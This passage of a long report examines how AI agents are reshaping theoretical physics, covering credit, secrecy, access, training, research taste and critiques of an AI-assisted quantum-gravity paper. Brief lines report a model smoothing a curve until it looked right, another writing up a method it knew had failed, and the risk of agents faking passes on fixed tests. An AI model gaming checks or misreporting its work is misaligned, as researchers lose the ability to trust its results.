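A vague acknowledgment can cause resentment. In the comments on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a reader complained that one of the physicist Stephen Hsu's papers mentioned only peripheral help from AI, while Hsu described its role in a separate article. The reader thought this must break the journal's rules. According to Woit, others believed that Hsu should have listed the model as a co-author. Doing so would fit poorly with arXiv's policy, since a model can't take responsibility for a mistake or serve a suspension.

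*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme for mathematics. Authors would disclose what AI did, such as searching the literature, doing algebra or repairing a proof. Evaluators would then give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have done, even if a person had done it by hand. Under this rule, Craig would get credit for his strategy, but a student would get none for spending a year on a calculation that an agent can do in an afternoon.

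Guo's scheme rewards the part of the work that is still scarce, but that part keeps changing. Schwartz had to correct Claude's work on the Sudakov shoulder many times in December 2025. A newer model might need fewer corrections, so an evaluator in 2027 might give Schwartz less credit than one would have given when the paper appeared. Evaluators using the scheme would need to judge a physicist's contribution against the tools available at the time of the work.

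The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof promised not to claim credit for what the AI had discovered, but its members wanted recognition for "the understanding they develop". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that nobody else could develop such an understanding while the committee kept the manuscript to itself. A large group of prominent theorists also criticised withholding such results.

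### Secrecy

According to Huxiu, Karch says that anyone who hears your idea can immediately set AI agents to work on it, so people who think they have a big idea have to be much more careful about whom they tell.

Physicists have long worried about being scooped, but slow calculations gave them some protection. Someone who heard an idea and needed three months to work it out would usually finish after the physicist who thought of it. If an AI agent can do the work in a day, a physicist who mentions an idea over lunch can lose the lead. On the nine-loop calculation, for example, Anthropic's physicists overtook Dixon's group within a month of von Hippel's public challenge.

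Secrecy and the large number of papers may reinforce each other. A physicist who is afraid to talk about an unfinished idea has a reason to publish it early, because a dated paper is the best proof of having had it first.

Some physicists have the same fear about AI companies. In October the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara hosted a workshop on AI. Craig told the participants that the workshop was not an OpenAI programme, but all six organisers worked for the company, five of them as visiting scientists. Woit heard that some sessions were restricted to academics because many participants thought the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. His account is second-hand, but the schedule does list sessions labelled academics-only.

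### Who pays, and who has access

Many of the physicists who report on what AI can do have some connection with a company that sells it. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription because, Kagan-Kans writes, the company "likes to see physicists using its models." When Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more tokens, Huxiu reports, he said he didn't know and would have to try, and the company gave them to him. He runs about 20 sessions with 10 to 20 agents each, so he may have 200 to 400 agents working at once.

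Others have closer ties to AI companies. Strominger and Craig, two of the main witnesses to the gluon result, were among the five visiting scientists and so now have positions at the company whose model produced it. One of the two coordinators of TheoPhysEval works at Google DeepMind, but there is little sign of favouritism, since Google's model finished well behind its two American competitors.

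A free subscription can't change whether Astra's answer to the black-string problem is correct, but it could easily affect how a physicist feels about the future of AI. It could just as easily affect whether running agents all night seems worthwhile, because someone who doesn't pay has no financial reason to stop. Karch's habits are therefore a poor guide to what a physicist with an ordinary budget should do.

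The physicists who commented on Woit's blog in late summer, writing as ordinary users for a sceptical audience, agreed with Karch and Schwartz about AI's usefulness for calculations but were much less impressed by its other abilities. Martinec, whose university had recently bought access to Claude, called it tremendously useful for numerical work but said that it had no physical intuition. He joked that it made mistakes ten times faster than he could. Another commenter, Zohar, said that AI was substantially speeding up a project with heavy numerics, but that discussing a conceptual problem with it was a waste of time in 99 percent of cases.

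Almost anyone can afford a single calculation. Larger projects cost more, but still little compared with a research grant. Huxiu reports that a Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI used about 400 million tokens over several months on a paper about quantum gravity. That many tokens would cost about $1,250 at the average price of Astra's tokens in TheoPhysEval. A student without a grant might find this hard to afford, and could use DeepSeek's model, which is much cheaper but less accurate.

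Researchers can't buy access to models that the companies haven't released. The Yang–Mills proof came from one of these, and Tilloy believes that the internal models are a generation ahead of the public ones. Woit reports that the Santa Barbara workshop led a small group of American theorists to seek preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group, which calls itself the Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science, describes its work as a pilot and promises "broad access to AI resources" later. It had not named its members when Woit wrote, but he had heard that a committee was considering whom to admit from abroad. Until it admits theorists from abroad, the arrangement excludes Raju, who organised the test that showed how good the models were.

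### What calculations taught

Young theorists have traditionally proved themselves by calculating. Raju took up physics after his performance in the International Physics Olympiad, a problem-solving contest for school students, showed that he was talented. Universities then set more problems to choose graduate students and to decide which of them may go on to research. A student's first research project is often another calculation. Chandra and colleagues note that it introduces the student to the literature and teaches the techniques.

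For Schwartz's second-year students, a first project is also a chance to "make mistakes in a controlled setting" and build confidence. The resulting paper was only one reason for doing such a project, but it helped justify the supervisor's time and the student's salary.

That justification is now weaker. Duraisamy (2026), in *Tipping points*, argues that one professor with good taste, deep knowledge and modern tools can do what used to require a few students. He had met professors who said they now did more research than most or all of their PhD students. Most professors presumably take students both to get results and to train physicists, and only the first reason has weakened.

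Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for now because he wants a clearer idea of what they would face. This is considerate to prospective students, since a doctorate takes years and he can't tell them what a theorist will do when they finish. But if many supervisors did the same, the field would have fewer people in the 2030s who could tell whether an agent's work made sense.

### Whether students can skip the drill

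According to Huxiu's summary, Karch believes that students come to understand a concept by doing enough mechanical problems, and he doesn't see how young people can skip this stage.

The pendulum gives a small example. The formula for its period contains θ₀² and θ₀⁴ but no odd powers of the starting angle θ₀. A student who begins with a general series also has to work out the coefficients of θ₀ and θ₀³, and finds after a page of algebra that both are zero. The student may then wonder why. The odd terms vanish because a swing from the left takes as long as a swing from the right, so the period can't change when θ₀ changes sign. Next time, the student will use the symmetry first and skip that algebra. Someone who gets the finished formula from an agent could notice the same thing, but has much less reason to look.

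Schwartz's projects support Karch's view. His decades as a physicist let him spot Claude's mistakes in physics, but he lacked that judgement in biology, even with the best models available to him.

Tilloy, by contrast, says that the models can now do most of the day-to-day work that junior theorists did during their PhDs, and that spending too much time on that work will soon be "unprofessional, like bringing a coloring book to work." He wants physicists to move up to more abstract questions and to give up some understanding of the lower levels, as they did when they stopped extracting square roots by hand. Students who don't have to spend a year on algebra could start on larger questions much earlier.

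The comparison with square roots is only partly convincing. A calculator gives the right root every time, so its user loses little by forgetting the method, but an agent may use a five-dimensional formula in four dimensions, and its user has to notice the mistake. Tilloy himself learned physics by filling whole notebooks with calculations. He also allows for Karch's position when he writes that researchers are no longer the product of research "at least after they are done with their PhDs", which suggests that during a PhD they still are.

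AI may help students more as a tutor than as a calculator. Krishnan used to drop ideas that took him too far outside his own subject, but he does so less often now that a model can teach him the basics. Another commenter on Woit's blog, Moshe, finds that models can turn highly mathematical subjects into explicit examples, so outsiders don't have to learn the language first. A beginner might benefit even more than they do. But an anonymous commenter noticed that ChatGPT's explanations seemed knowledgeable on subjects he didn't understand and rather shallow on those he did, and a beginner understands few subjects well enough to notice the difference.

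All of these people are already physicists, so their experience can't show what happens to someone who never practised calculating by hand. Direct evidence is scarce. *Material on AI for students* (Coslovich 2026), a reading list from the University of Trieste, includes several studies of how physics students and professors use AI and what they think of it. It is harder to find out whether research students learn less when they hand over the calculations. A department could test this by having some students do their first project by hand and others with an agent, then giving both groups a faulty derivation to correct. The results would take a year or two, and the agents would have changed by then.

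Demers puts less weight on calculation than Karch does. She told the meeting in March that physicists advance their field by generating hypotheses, conducting experiments, validating results, quantifying uncertainties and sharing knowledge, and that "none of this changes with the adoption of AI". She welcomes AI for adjusting the many settings of an experiment at Fermilab, but Quanta Magazine reports that she has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. Her list is a sensible guide to what students still need to learn, but it leaves open how a theory student will learn to validate a result without having produced many. Demers is an experimentalist, so her own students still have equipment to run.

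### Careers

Early-career physicists have had little practical advice. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a session at the same meeting on "future-proofing your science career", where a crowd of them came for guidance and heard a debate about whether machines would surpass human intelligence. The speakers broadly agreed that people would contribute taste or good questions. Both are hard to demonstrate on a job application early in a career, especially for someone whose supervisor chose their research question.

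Hiring committees used to be able to tell from a correct and difficult first paper that a student could calculate, but now the student may just have had access to a good AI model. Committees could rely more on blackboard interviews or on letters from people they know, but letters favour students with famous supervisors. An anonymous exam without AI would be fairer, although it would test a skill that physicists need less than before.

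Some students have found a temporary use for that skill. Huxiu reports that they earn 80 to 100 dollars an hour writing problems for companies that supply training data to AI developers. The rate is credible because DataAnnotation's *Train AI in Physics Reasoning* advertises pay starting at 50 to 100 dollars or more. The company wants people to evaluate derivations from the laws of electromagnetism, check units in quantum field theory and verify arguments that use conservation laws. These tasks are similar to the drill that Karch recommends, and the students who do them are helping to build the systems that make it hard to earn a living from such work. An hour's pay at the rates Huxiu reports would cover the cost of Astra's attempts at about 35 to 40 of the problems in TheoPhysEval.

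Karch thinks the work is a nice extra income but not a career, and notes that it doesn't come with health insurance. It may not last long either. The companies want more problems with checkable answers because models now learn largely by attempting them, but Tilloy says strong models already help design the training tasks for their successors.

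## Choosing the question and judging the theory

The problems that students sell to data companies must have checkable answers. Two parts of a theorist's work seldom produce such answers. A theorist has to choose a question, changing it if it proves too hard, and someone has to judge whether the resulting theory is any good. Physicists who expect people to remain useful usually point to one of these tasks.

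### Research taste

Chandra and colleagues, whose test showed how well agents calculate, were much less impressed by the questions agents propose. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist would probably find dull. They were also poor at replacing a problem that was too hard with an easier one that was just as interesting.

The three-body problem illustrates this skill. Newton's laws give two bodies, such as the Sun and Jupiter, simple orbits, but there is no similarly simple formula for three. A theorist who gets stuck can assume the third body is too light to disturb the other two. The problem is still hard, but it now has a clear result. A small body can share Jupiter's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of or behind the planet, and will stay near that position as long as the Sun is more than about 25 times as heavy as Jupiter. The Sun is about 1,000 times as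 heavy, and thousands of asteroids move in this way. Removing the third body would make the problem easier but leave nothing of interest, and repeating the calculation for a planet 3 percent heavier would be a boring follow-up.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify any of this. Their remarks are based on their own experience and on conversations, and they accept that other researchers' experiences may differ. They make no prediction about future agents. The tests of whole research projects give their view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote up a method that it had already found to fail. But the instructions in those tests fixed the goal, so the agent had little freedom to choose a better one.

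A blind comparison could roughly measure taste in choosing problems. Physicists and agents could each propose problems in the same narrow field, an editor could rewrite them in the same style, and experts could pick the more interesting problem from each pair without knowing who wrote it. With 100 pairs, experts who had no preference would choose the physicists' problem between 40 and 60 times in most trials, so the test would detect only a fairly large difference. A bigger difficulty is that physicists' sense of what is interesting is, as Chandra and colleagues put it, "far from a consensus". The experts might choose whatever is in fashion, and a question's value may take a decade to become clear.

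Agents may be worse at choosing a question than at calculating, for at least two plausible reasons. Physicists publish the questions that worked out and rarely describe the ones they abandoned, so a model's training data contain many finished calculations and very few accounts of someone changing course. Training on fixed problems may make this weakness worse. An agent that replaced the black-string problem with a better one would have scored zero on TheoPhysEval.

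Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind thinks the weakness is more fundamental. In his March talk, reported by Physics World, he said that "LLMs generate the consensus response to hard questions", whereas physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus, and that AI is incapable of this. That last claim now looks too strong, since Astra contradicted several specialists about their own problems and was right each time. It is also easy to get unusual suggestions from a model by asking for a hundred, but it is hard to know which one to keep. A program can check every guess for a Feynman integral against an independent number and discard the failures, but no such program exists for research questions, so somebody with taste has to choose.

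### The argument from checkability

The lack of an automatic test is also the main reason for thinking that physics may hold out longer than mathematics. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answers.
2. Mathematics has such a check, because programs like Lean can verify a proof.
3. The deepest questions in physics have no such check.
4. AI will therefore make slower progress on them.

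According to Huxiu, Aaronson said in the interviews that AI succeeded first in mathematics and programming because both have a self-contained way of testing answers, which training requires. A developer can give a model the same problem many times, have a program mark each attempt, and make the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success.

This is probably right, although the two fields have more in common than checking. Neither needs a laboratory, and AI companies write a lot of code themselves, so they had good reason to improve their models at coding first. Models have also become good at explaining papers and summarising a literature, even though no program can certify the results. Automatic checking therefore seems to speed up progress a great deal without being essential to it. Well-posed physics calculations fit the pattern too, because their answers can be checked against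 a key.

AI's record on the second step over the past few months is hard to dispute. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Huxiu a machine verified the roughly 17 million lines of proof code. But a proof checker such as Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, so mathematicians, like physicists, have no automatic test of taste. AI has transformed mathematics despite this, partly because the field had a large stock of famous, precisely stated open problems. A request for the quantum theory of gravity is far less precise.

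Harlow's case for the third step is that nobody knows the rules for recognising a correct theory of quantum gravity. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, gives a more general reason in Chang's article, which is that a theory can be entirely consistent and still not describe nature.

It is easy to invent such a theory. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. For a planet in a circular orbit, the year would then grow as the square of the orbit's radius, r², instead of as r^(3/2). Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the two laws predict

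- inverse square: 1.524^(3/2) = 1.88 Earth years
- inverse cube: 1.524² = 2.32 Earth years

Lean could verify both derivations, but we can learn which law to keep only by observing Mars, whose orbit takes 1.88 years. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon conceded a similar point about physics in general. He said that only part of theoretical physics can be formally verified, and that no paper can prove on its own that it describes nature.

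The third step is still a little overstated, because a proposed theory has to pass many tests that need no new experiment. It must not contradict itself, and it must agree with Einstein's theory wherever that theory is known to work. A computer can help with much of this testing. Such tests can show that a theory is wrong, but several rival theories might pass them all.

Schwartz thinks the obstacle is temporary and expects AI to take over most of the creative steps soon. This doesn't really answer Harlow, since an agent's ability to invent theories doesn't make it able to tell which of them is true. Schwartz and Harlow could both be right, in which case physicists would receive excellent-looking theories much faster than they could judge them.

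Schwartz's side can reasonably reply that human theorists never had a proof checker for their theories either, and they still arrived at general relativity and quantum mechanics. If people can learn to judge a theory, perhaps a model can learn it from them. But the model would have few judgements to learn from. Lean can check proofs continuously, while a physicist who needs a week to referee a long paper gets through about 50 a year. The referees would also disagree, so a model trained on their verdicts would get conflicting answers. 4gravitons' *Why Quantum Gravity Is Controversial* (2024) says that scientists should reserve judgement when they have neither a proof nor an experiment. Instead, supporters of string theory, loop quantum gravity and other approaches have argued bitterly for decades.

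The argument is therefore quite convincing for quantum gravity but much less so for other parts of physics. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, points out that standards of evidence vary widely across physics and that machine learning has entered the field unevenly as a result. Someone with a theory of a new material may be able to have a sample made and measured within months. If AI's judgement improves with feedback, it should improve first in the study of materials.

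### Why no collider can settle quantum gravity

Karch puts the difficulty in quantum gravity down to experiment, and says that ideas are not in short supply. Gravity is so weak between individual particles that its quantum effects are far too small to see. When two particles collide with total energy E, the strength of gravity between them is roughly

G E² / (ħc⁵) = (E / E_P)²

where G is Newton's constant and E_P, the Planck energy, is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. Quantum effects of gravity become strong when this number is close to 1. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful collider ever built, reaches 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV. The Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times higher. Squaring the ratio makes gravity's effect in the collider about one part in 10³⁰, which is hopelessly small.

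A machine of the same type with 9 × 10¹⁴ times the energy would need a ring with a radius of about 400 light-years, and a proton would take some 2,500 years to complete one lap. Magnets keep the protons on a circular path, and a proton with twice the momentum bends half as sharply in the same magnetic field. The radius of the ring therefore has to grow in proportion to the energy. The present ring has a radius of about 4.2 kilometres, and multiplying this by 9 × 10¹⁴ gives 3.8 × 10¹⁵ kilometres.

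Even this is too optimistic. Charged particles on a curved path give off radiation, and at these energies the protons would lose all their energy long before completing a lap. Each proton's energy is also divided among the quarks and gluons inside it, so two protons with the Planck energy between them would rarely produce a collision that used all of it. Magnets a hundred times as strong would shrink the ring, but its radius would still be four light-years. Some theories with extra dimensions would greatly lower the necessary energy, perhaps to within reach of a real collider, but experiments at the existing one have found no sign of this.

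Physicists can also look for indirect effects, where a tiny influence builds up until it becomes measurable. Some proposals for quantum gravity imply that light of very high energy travels slightly slower or faster than ordinary light. In the simplest version, the difference in arrival time is about

Δt = (E / E_P) × (travel time)

For a photon of 31 GeV that has travelled for seven billion years, the delay would be a little over half a second. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a photon of about that energy from a burst about that far away, and it arrived within a second of the burst's first light. Analysis of the burst put tight limits on the simplest version of the effect. This is an impressive test of physics at the Planck energy, but most approaches to quantum gravity don't firmly predict such a delay, so the result isn't evidence for or against them.

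Another test might fit on a laboratory bench. Quantum mechanics allows an object to be in a combination of two places at once. If two such objects influence each other only through gravity and become entangled, so that neither has its own quantum state, then gravity can hardly be an ordinary classical force. The size of the effect depends on Gm²t/(ħd). For two grains of mass m = 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, held d = 0.2 millimetres apart for t = 2.5 seconds, this is about 0.8, which is large enough to detect in principle. But experimenters have not yet put anything nearly that heavy in two clearly separate places at once.

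A positive result would count against the theory that Oppenheim is developing in *Postquantum gravity* (2026), in which gravity stays classical while matter is quantum. It would not help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, since gravity is quantum in both. By a common estimate that Huxiu cites, string theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. An observation that rules out one version of the theory may therefore leave a vast number of others.

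### A theory of quantum gravity written with Astra

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) gave physicists a real case to judge. The 83-page paper, which appeared on arXiv on 25 November, proposes a quantum version of Einstein's general theory of relativity for spacetime without matter. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, is a physicist at Stanford and works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026). In the acknowledgements, he credits many months of detailed exchanges with GPT-6 Astra for several of the calculations and proofs. OpenAI provided the computing.

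The paper doesn't specify which steps Astra produced. The atdotde blog post *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude cites a Brazilian news report on the division of labour. According to that report, Chandrasekaran said he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers. This account is third-hand, but it matches the division that most physicists in the interviews would recommend.

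The paper does not claim to present a theory of everything. It leaves out electrons, quarks and the other three forces, and it proposes no experiment. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, both shared it, and people online soon announced that AI had found such a theory.

Theorists usually start from a fixed spacetime, treat gravity as small ripples on it, and expand the answer in powers of G. Each order brings new infinities, and removing them takes more and more constants that only experiment could supply. Chandrasekaran avoids choosing a fixed spacetime and divides spacetime into regions called causal diamonds. A causal diamond is the region enclosed by two cones of light, one spreading out from an event and the other converging on a later event.

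Einstein's equations restrict what can happen on any surface, which makes them difficult to turn into a quantum theory. On a cone of light these restrictions become much simpler, because they can be solved separately along each ray. This leaves two functions that can be chosen freely along the rays, corresponding to the two kinds of gravitational wave, and some data at the corner where the cones meet. Chandrasekaran applies the rules of quantum mechanics to these functions and the corner data, then joins neighbouring diamonds by adding up all the quantum states on the boundary they share.

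In July, Ciambelli and Klinger (2026) took a closely related approach in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*. They also started with data on two intersecting surfaces of light, quantized each surface separately, and then glued them together at the corner.

Chandrasekaran's most striking result concerns a pair of gravitons that appear and disappear again on a cone of light. The usual expansion gives infinity, but he adds up the possibilities before expanding and gets a finite formula. There is nothing suspicious about this in itself. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

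∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

For g = 0.01, the original integral equals 4.62. Expanding in powers of g before integrating introduces an infinity, because the first term is then the integral of 1/x, which diverges.

He also argues that in four-dimensional spacetime, a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, although he finds infinitely many in a simplified theory of gravity with one dimension of space. In four dimensions, gravitational waves affect how far the light rays run before they reach the corner, so limiting the diamond's size also limits the waves inside it. He concludes that this makes the number of states finite.

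The paper then turns to black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Chandrasekaran recovers their formula along with a small logarithmic correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method more than a decade ago. 新智元 gives the coefficient as 106/45 in both calculations. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the main term is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is a few hundred, so nobody will ever measure it, but it is useful as a check on the theory. Physicists can work out the correction from low-energy gravity alone, without knowing what happens at the Planck energy, so every sound theory of pure gravity should give the same coefficient. Agreement therefore shows only that nothing has gone wrong at this point.

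### The critics

The first detailed criticism came a day later. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls the paper the work of a serious physicist but says it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity."

Some of his objections apply to the whole strategy of starting with a classical theory and turning its variables into quantum ones. The classical theory doesn't determine the result. In classical mechanics, the product of a position squared and a momentum squared is x²p², whatever the order. In quantum mechanics the order matters, and two reasonable versions of the product differ:

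xp²x − ½(x²p² + p²x²) = ħ²

Each choice can lead to a different quantum theory, and none is guaranteed to reproduce Einstein's theory at large scales. Oppenheim accepts that the classical part of the paper looks sound. But Chandrasekaran solved the restrictions before applying quantum mechanics, which can be done in more than one way, and didn't check in the paper whether imposing them afterwards would give the same theory.

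His more specific objections concern missing steps. He says the paper obtains the black hole's entropy by an older, less direct argument rather than by counting its quantum states. That argument requires the number of states to be finite, and in his reading the proof of finiteness assumes a quantity, the trace, which is finite only if the number of states is. He also says the derivation of Einstein's equations relies on a Hamiltonian, the energy operator, which the paper never constructs.

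The remaining objection is about the central symmetry of general relativity, which is that the physics must not depend on how anyone labels the points of spacetime. Oppenheim writes that the paper imposes this as an axiom and never shows that a theory satisfying the axioms exists. Chandrasekaran contradicts this in the paper's introduction, where he writes that an appendix shows his version of gravity satisfies them. Whether the appendix succeeds is a mathematical question that other physicists can settle by checking the argument.

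新智元 reports that Geoff Penington of Berkeley raised a different objection. As far as he could tell, the whole basic construction would work equally well for a certain simple field theory with the same kind of infinities as gravity. Physicists believe this simpler theory doesn't exist as a complete quantum theory, so if the method appears to construct it, something is wrong with the method. Similarly, although 97 is prime, a proof of this must contain a mistake if every step also works for 91, which is 7 × 13.

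One of the paper's main claims shows how this could happen. Chandrasekaran says that every sum over intermediate states converges. In the conversation on atdotde, Claude says this follows from a standard inequality and the assumption that probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a system can pass through two intermediate states. The amplitudes for reaching them are 0.6 and 0.8, and the amplitudes for going from them to the final state are 0.8 and 0.6. The squares in each pair add up to 1, and the sum of the products is 0.96. In any consistent quantum theory, the sum can never exceed 1 in size, however many intermediate states there are. Convergence would therefore follow from having a consistent theory, so it isn't evidence that Chandrasekaran has one. If Claude has read the paper correctly, the main task is to show that the states and their evolution exist, and both Penington and Oppenheim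 doubt that he has done so.

| Claim | Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Sums over intermediate states converge | The same construction seems to work for a theory that doesn't exist (Penington) | A step that works for gravity and fails for the simpler theory |
| A diamond of limited size has finitely many states | The proof assumes a finite trace (Oppenheim) | A derivation of the finite trace from something else |
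| The theory gives the entropy of a black hole | It doesn't count the states (Oppenheim) | A direct count |
| The theory respects the symmetry of general relativity | The symmetry is only an axiom (Oppenheim) | A check of the appendix that claims to satisfy the axioms |
| Einstein's equations emerge at low energy | The argument uses a Hamiltonian that is never constructed (Oppenheim) | An explicit construction |

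Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory and compare the paper with each. They listed 21, and by their count the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. This count is weaker evidence than the specific objections, because sidestepping an obstacle is respectable if the new route is sound, and AI reviewers have a record of raising false alarms, especially about mathematics. Oppenheim knows the subject well enough to be confident of the overall verdict, but says he hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work.

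Oppenheim has a rival theory to promote, so his general remarks about the strategy deserve extra scrutiny. This conflict of interest matters much less for the missing steps, since any specialist can look for the Hamiltonian. He also publishes the weaknesses of his own theory. In his account of the theory, he complains that such candour is rare because people compete for funding and prefer to discuss the problems over lunch.

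So far, the paper offers an interesting proposal but has not established a quantum theory of gravity. Penington's objection seems the most serious, because it concerns the foundations and isn't a matter of taste. 新智元 reports that he, Maldacena and Strominger are among those thanked in the acknowledgements for discussions or comments on the draft, so he had presumably thought about the project before it became famous.

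The dispute also bears on the argument from checkability. Nearly everything in the table is a question of mathematics or logic that can be answered without an experiment. A proof assistant could in principle detect a circular argument if somebody wrote the definitions precisely enough. Harlow's difficulty would arise only if the theory passed these checks and physicists had to decide whether it describes nature. For now, the bottleneck is that nobody has time to read papers any more, as the atdotde author remarks. He had only skimmed this one before discussing it with Claude, and he concludes that important issues remain.

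Oppenheim expects many more papers like this one and wants the field to agree on tests that every candidate theory must pass. He suggests three: the theory should obtain the entropy of a black hole by counting states, respect the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. He would also like researchers on each approach to publish a list of its obstacles. The tests and lists would help human and AI referees. They would also give AI agents goals, but an agent that knows the three tests may learn to write papers that only appear to pass them, much as Claude once smoothed a curve until it looked right.

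### "Shut up and calculate"

Some physicists hope that AI will give them more time for this kind of judgement, and for concepts in general. In the middle of the last century, quantum mechanics worked extremely well but nobody was sure what it meant, and physicists developed a habit of not asking. "Shut up and calculate" became the slogan for this attitude. Chandra and colleagues suggest that theorists may now need to "stop and think" instead, and Raju has said the same in a talk. Kagan-Kans also thinks physicists may be able to calculate less, at least for a while, and return to older, more conceptual ways of working.

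Einstein, who was not famous for his calculations, is the model for this. Huxiu describes his thought experiments as a way of pursuing a contradiction until one side had to be abandoned. Quantum gravity suits this method because there is relatively little to calculate until someone has the right idea. Maldacena's best-known contribution began with such an idea, that everything in a region of space might be encoded on its distant boundary, like a hologram.

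The entropy formula that Chandrasekaran had to reproduce also goes back to a thought experiment. Suppose somebody drops a cup of hot tea into a black hole. The tea has entropy, a measure of its disorder, and total entropy is never supposed to fall. But once the tea is inside, nobody outside can find its entropy. Either the law fails or the black hole has its own entropy, which grew when the tea fell in. Hawking had shown that the area of a black hole's horizon never shrinks in classical physics, so Bekenstein proposed that the black hole's entropy was proportional to that area.

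The argument takes a few lines, and an agent that calculated perfectly would have had no reason to start on it. But it doesn't give the correct entropy, and Bekenstein's estimate was about nine times too small. Hawking found the correct factor of one quarter in 1974 through a long and difficult calculation of how quantum fields behave near a horizon, and he discovered along the way that black holes give off radiation.

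A theorist with Bekenstein's idea today could hand the second part to an agent and perhaps have the factor by the evening. Physicists could quickly test ideas that once had to wait for someone with the right technique, and they would spend less time on bad ones. But handing over the calculation carries a risk, because the most surprising part of the result came out of it. Hawking expected to find no steady radiation from a black hole that wasn't rotating, and was annoyed when his equations produced it. An agent might have reported the radiation as the main result, or it might have taken it for an error and removed it. Whoever read the output would have needed to know enough about the calculation to judge whether the agent was right.

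## What physicists expect, and what they would accept

Physicists disagree about how long agents will need such a reader. Several have made predictions with dates, and some of the earlier ones are already obsolete.

### Forecasts and how to test them

Schwartz made the boldest forecast in the interviews. According to Huxiu, he expects AI to do most of the creative steps and write whole papers on its own by the summer of 2027. A year later, he thinks, people won't understand what it is doing. Aaronson says physicists he knows put physics six to 12 months behind mathematics. Raju expects AI to do the calculating and people the thinking for at least some months, and doesn't know what will happen after that.

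Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he co-founded Anthropic. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk at the particle physics laboratory CERN, Kaplan (2024) argued that AI could plausibly be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. By early 2026, he suggested that AI might write papers as good as Witten's or Arkani-Hamed's within about three years.

Von Hippel replied in February in 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026). He accepted Kaplan's claim about the technology for the sake of argument but denied that it would put physicists out of work. Universities have separate budgets for hiring, and they want people who can win grants, which an AI system can't apply for. Von Hippel expects some subfields to adopt AI and others to forbid it. If funders do cut jobs, he thinks they will do so long before AI writes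 like Witten, because people who already want cuts can use AI to justify them today. He also expects no "obviously successful" theory of fundamental physics in the foreseeable future, meaning one that people need for everyday technology, as satellite navigation needs general relativity.

In October, more than 80 particle theorists signed a cautious assessment, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026). They already regard AI as a working research assistant, and think that current or near-term systems can automate many routine jobs, such as calculating what experiments imply for whole families of proposed particles. They give no date for AI that works as an autonomous scientist, and say only that it will take "significant experimentation". They wrote the paper for a US government programme on AI in science and ask the programme for computing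 power, so they had reason to stress both the promise of AI and the work still to do.

Most of these forecasts are too vague to be right or wrong as they stand. The table suggests a test for each.

| Forecast | Due | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most creative steps and writes whole papers (Schwartz) | Summer 2027 | Agents choose their own questions, and referees who don't know the author rate the papers as highly as a good postdoc's |
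| People can't understand AI's physics (Schwartz) | Summer 2028 | Specialists can't explain why a confirmed result is true, even after months of study |
| Physics is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics (physicists Aaronson knows) | During 2027 | AI answers a question that physicists had already listed among their most important |
| AI calculates while people think (Raju) | Early 2027, at least | New papers still credit people with the question and the strategy |
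| AI writes papers as good as Witten's (Kaplan) | Early 2029 | Theorists are as eager to read an AI's new paper as one of his |
| No obviously successful fundamental theory (von Hippel) | No date | Engineers still don't need one |

Testing Schwartz's first forecast requires letting the agent choose the question. FrontierPhysics isn't enough, because its contributors set the goal. The pass rate on that benchmark roughly tripled, from 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23 percent for Astra, and would reach about 70 percent if it tripled again. Agents could therefore do well on it by next summer without having shown that they can do most of the creative work.

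Bad writing could easily make his second forecast seem to have come true. Von Hippel found the mathematical papers by OpenAI's models hard to read, and said on 4 gravitons that a human author would have had to edit them heavily. A fair test would let specialists question the model about its argument before they gave up on understanding it.

Readers can track Raju's forecast through papers' acknowledgments, if they are detailed enough. In his acknowledgment, which Woit also quotes in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig credits the strategy to himself and the proof mainly to Astra. If physicists begin to credit the model with the strategy as well, the period Raju describes will be ending.

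### The record so far

In his March 2026 essay on the Sudakov shoulder, Schwartz judged that models had reached the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025 and a second-year student that December. "By blunt extrapolation", he expected them to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027.

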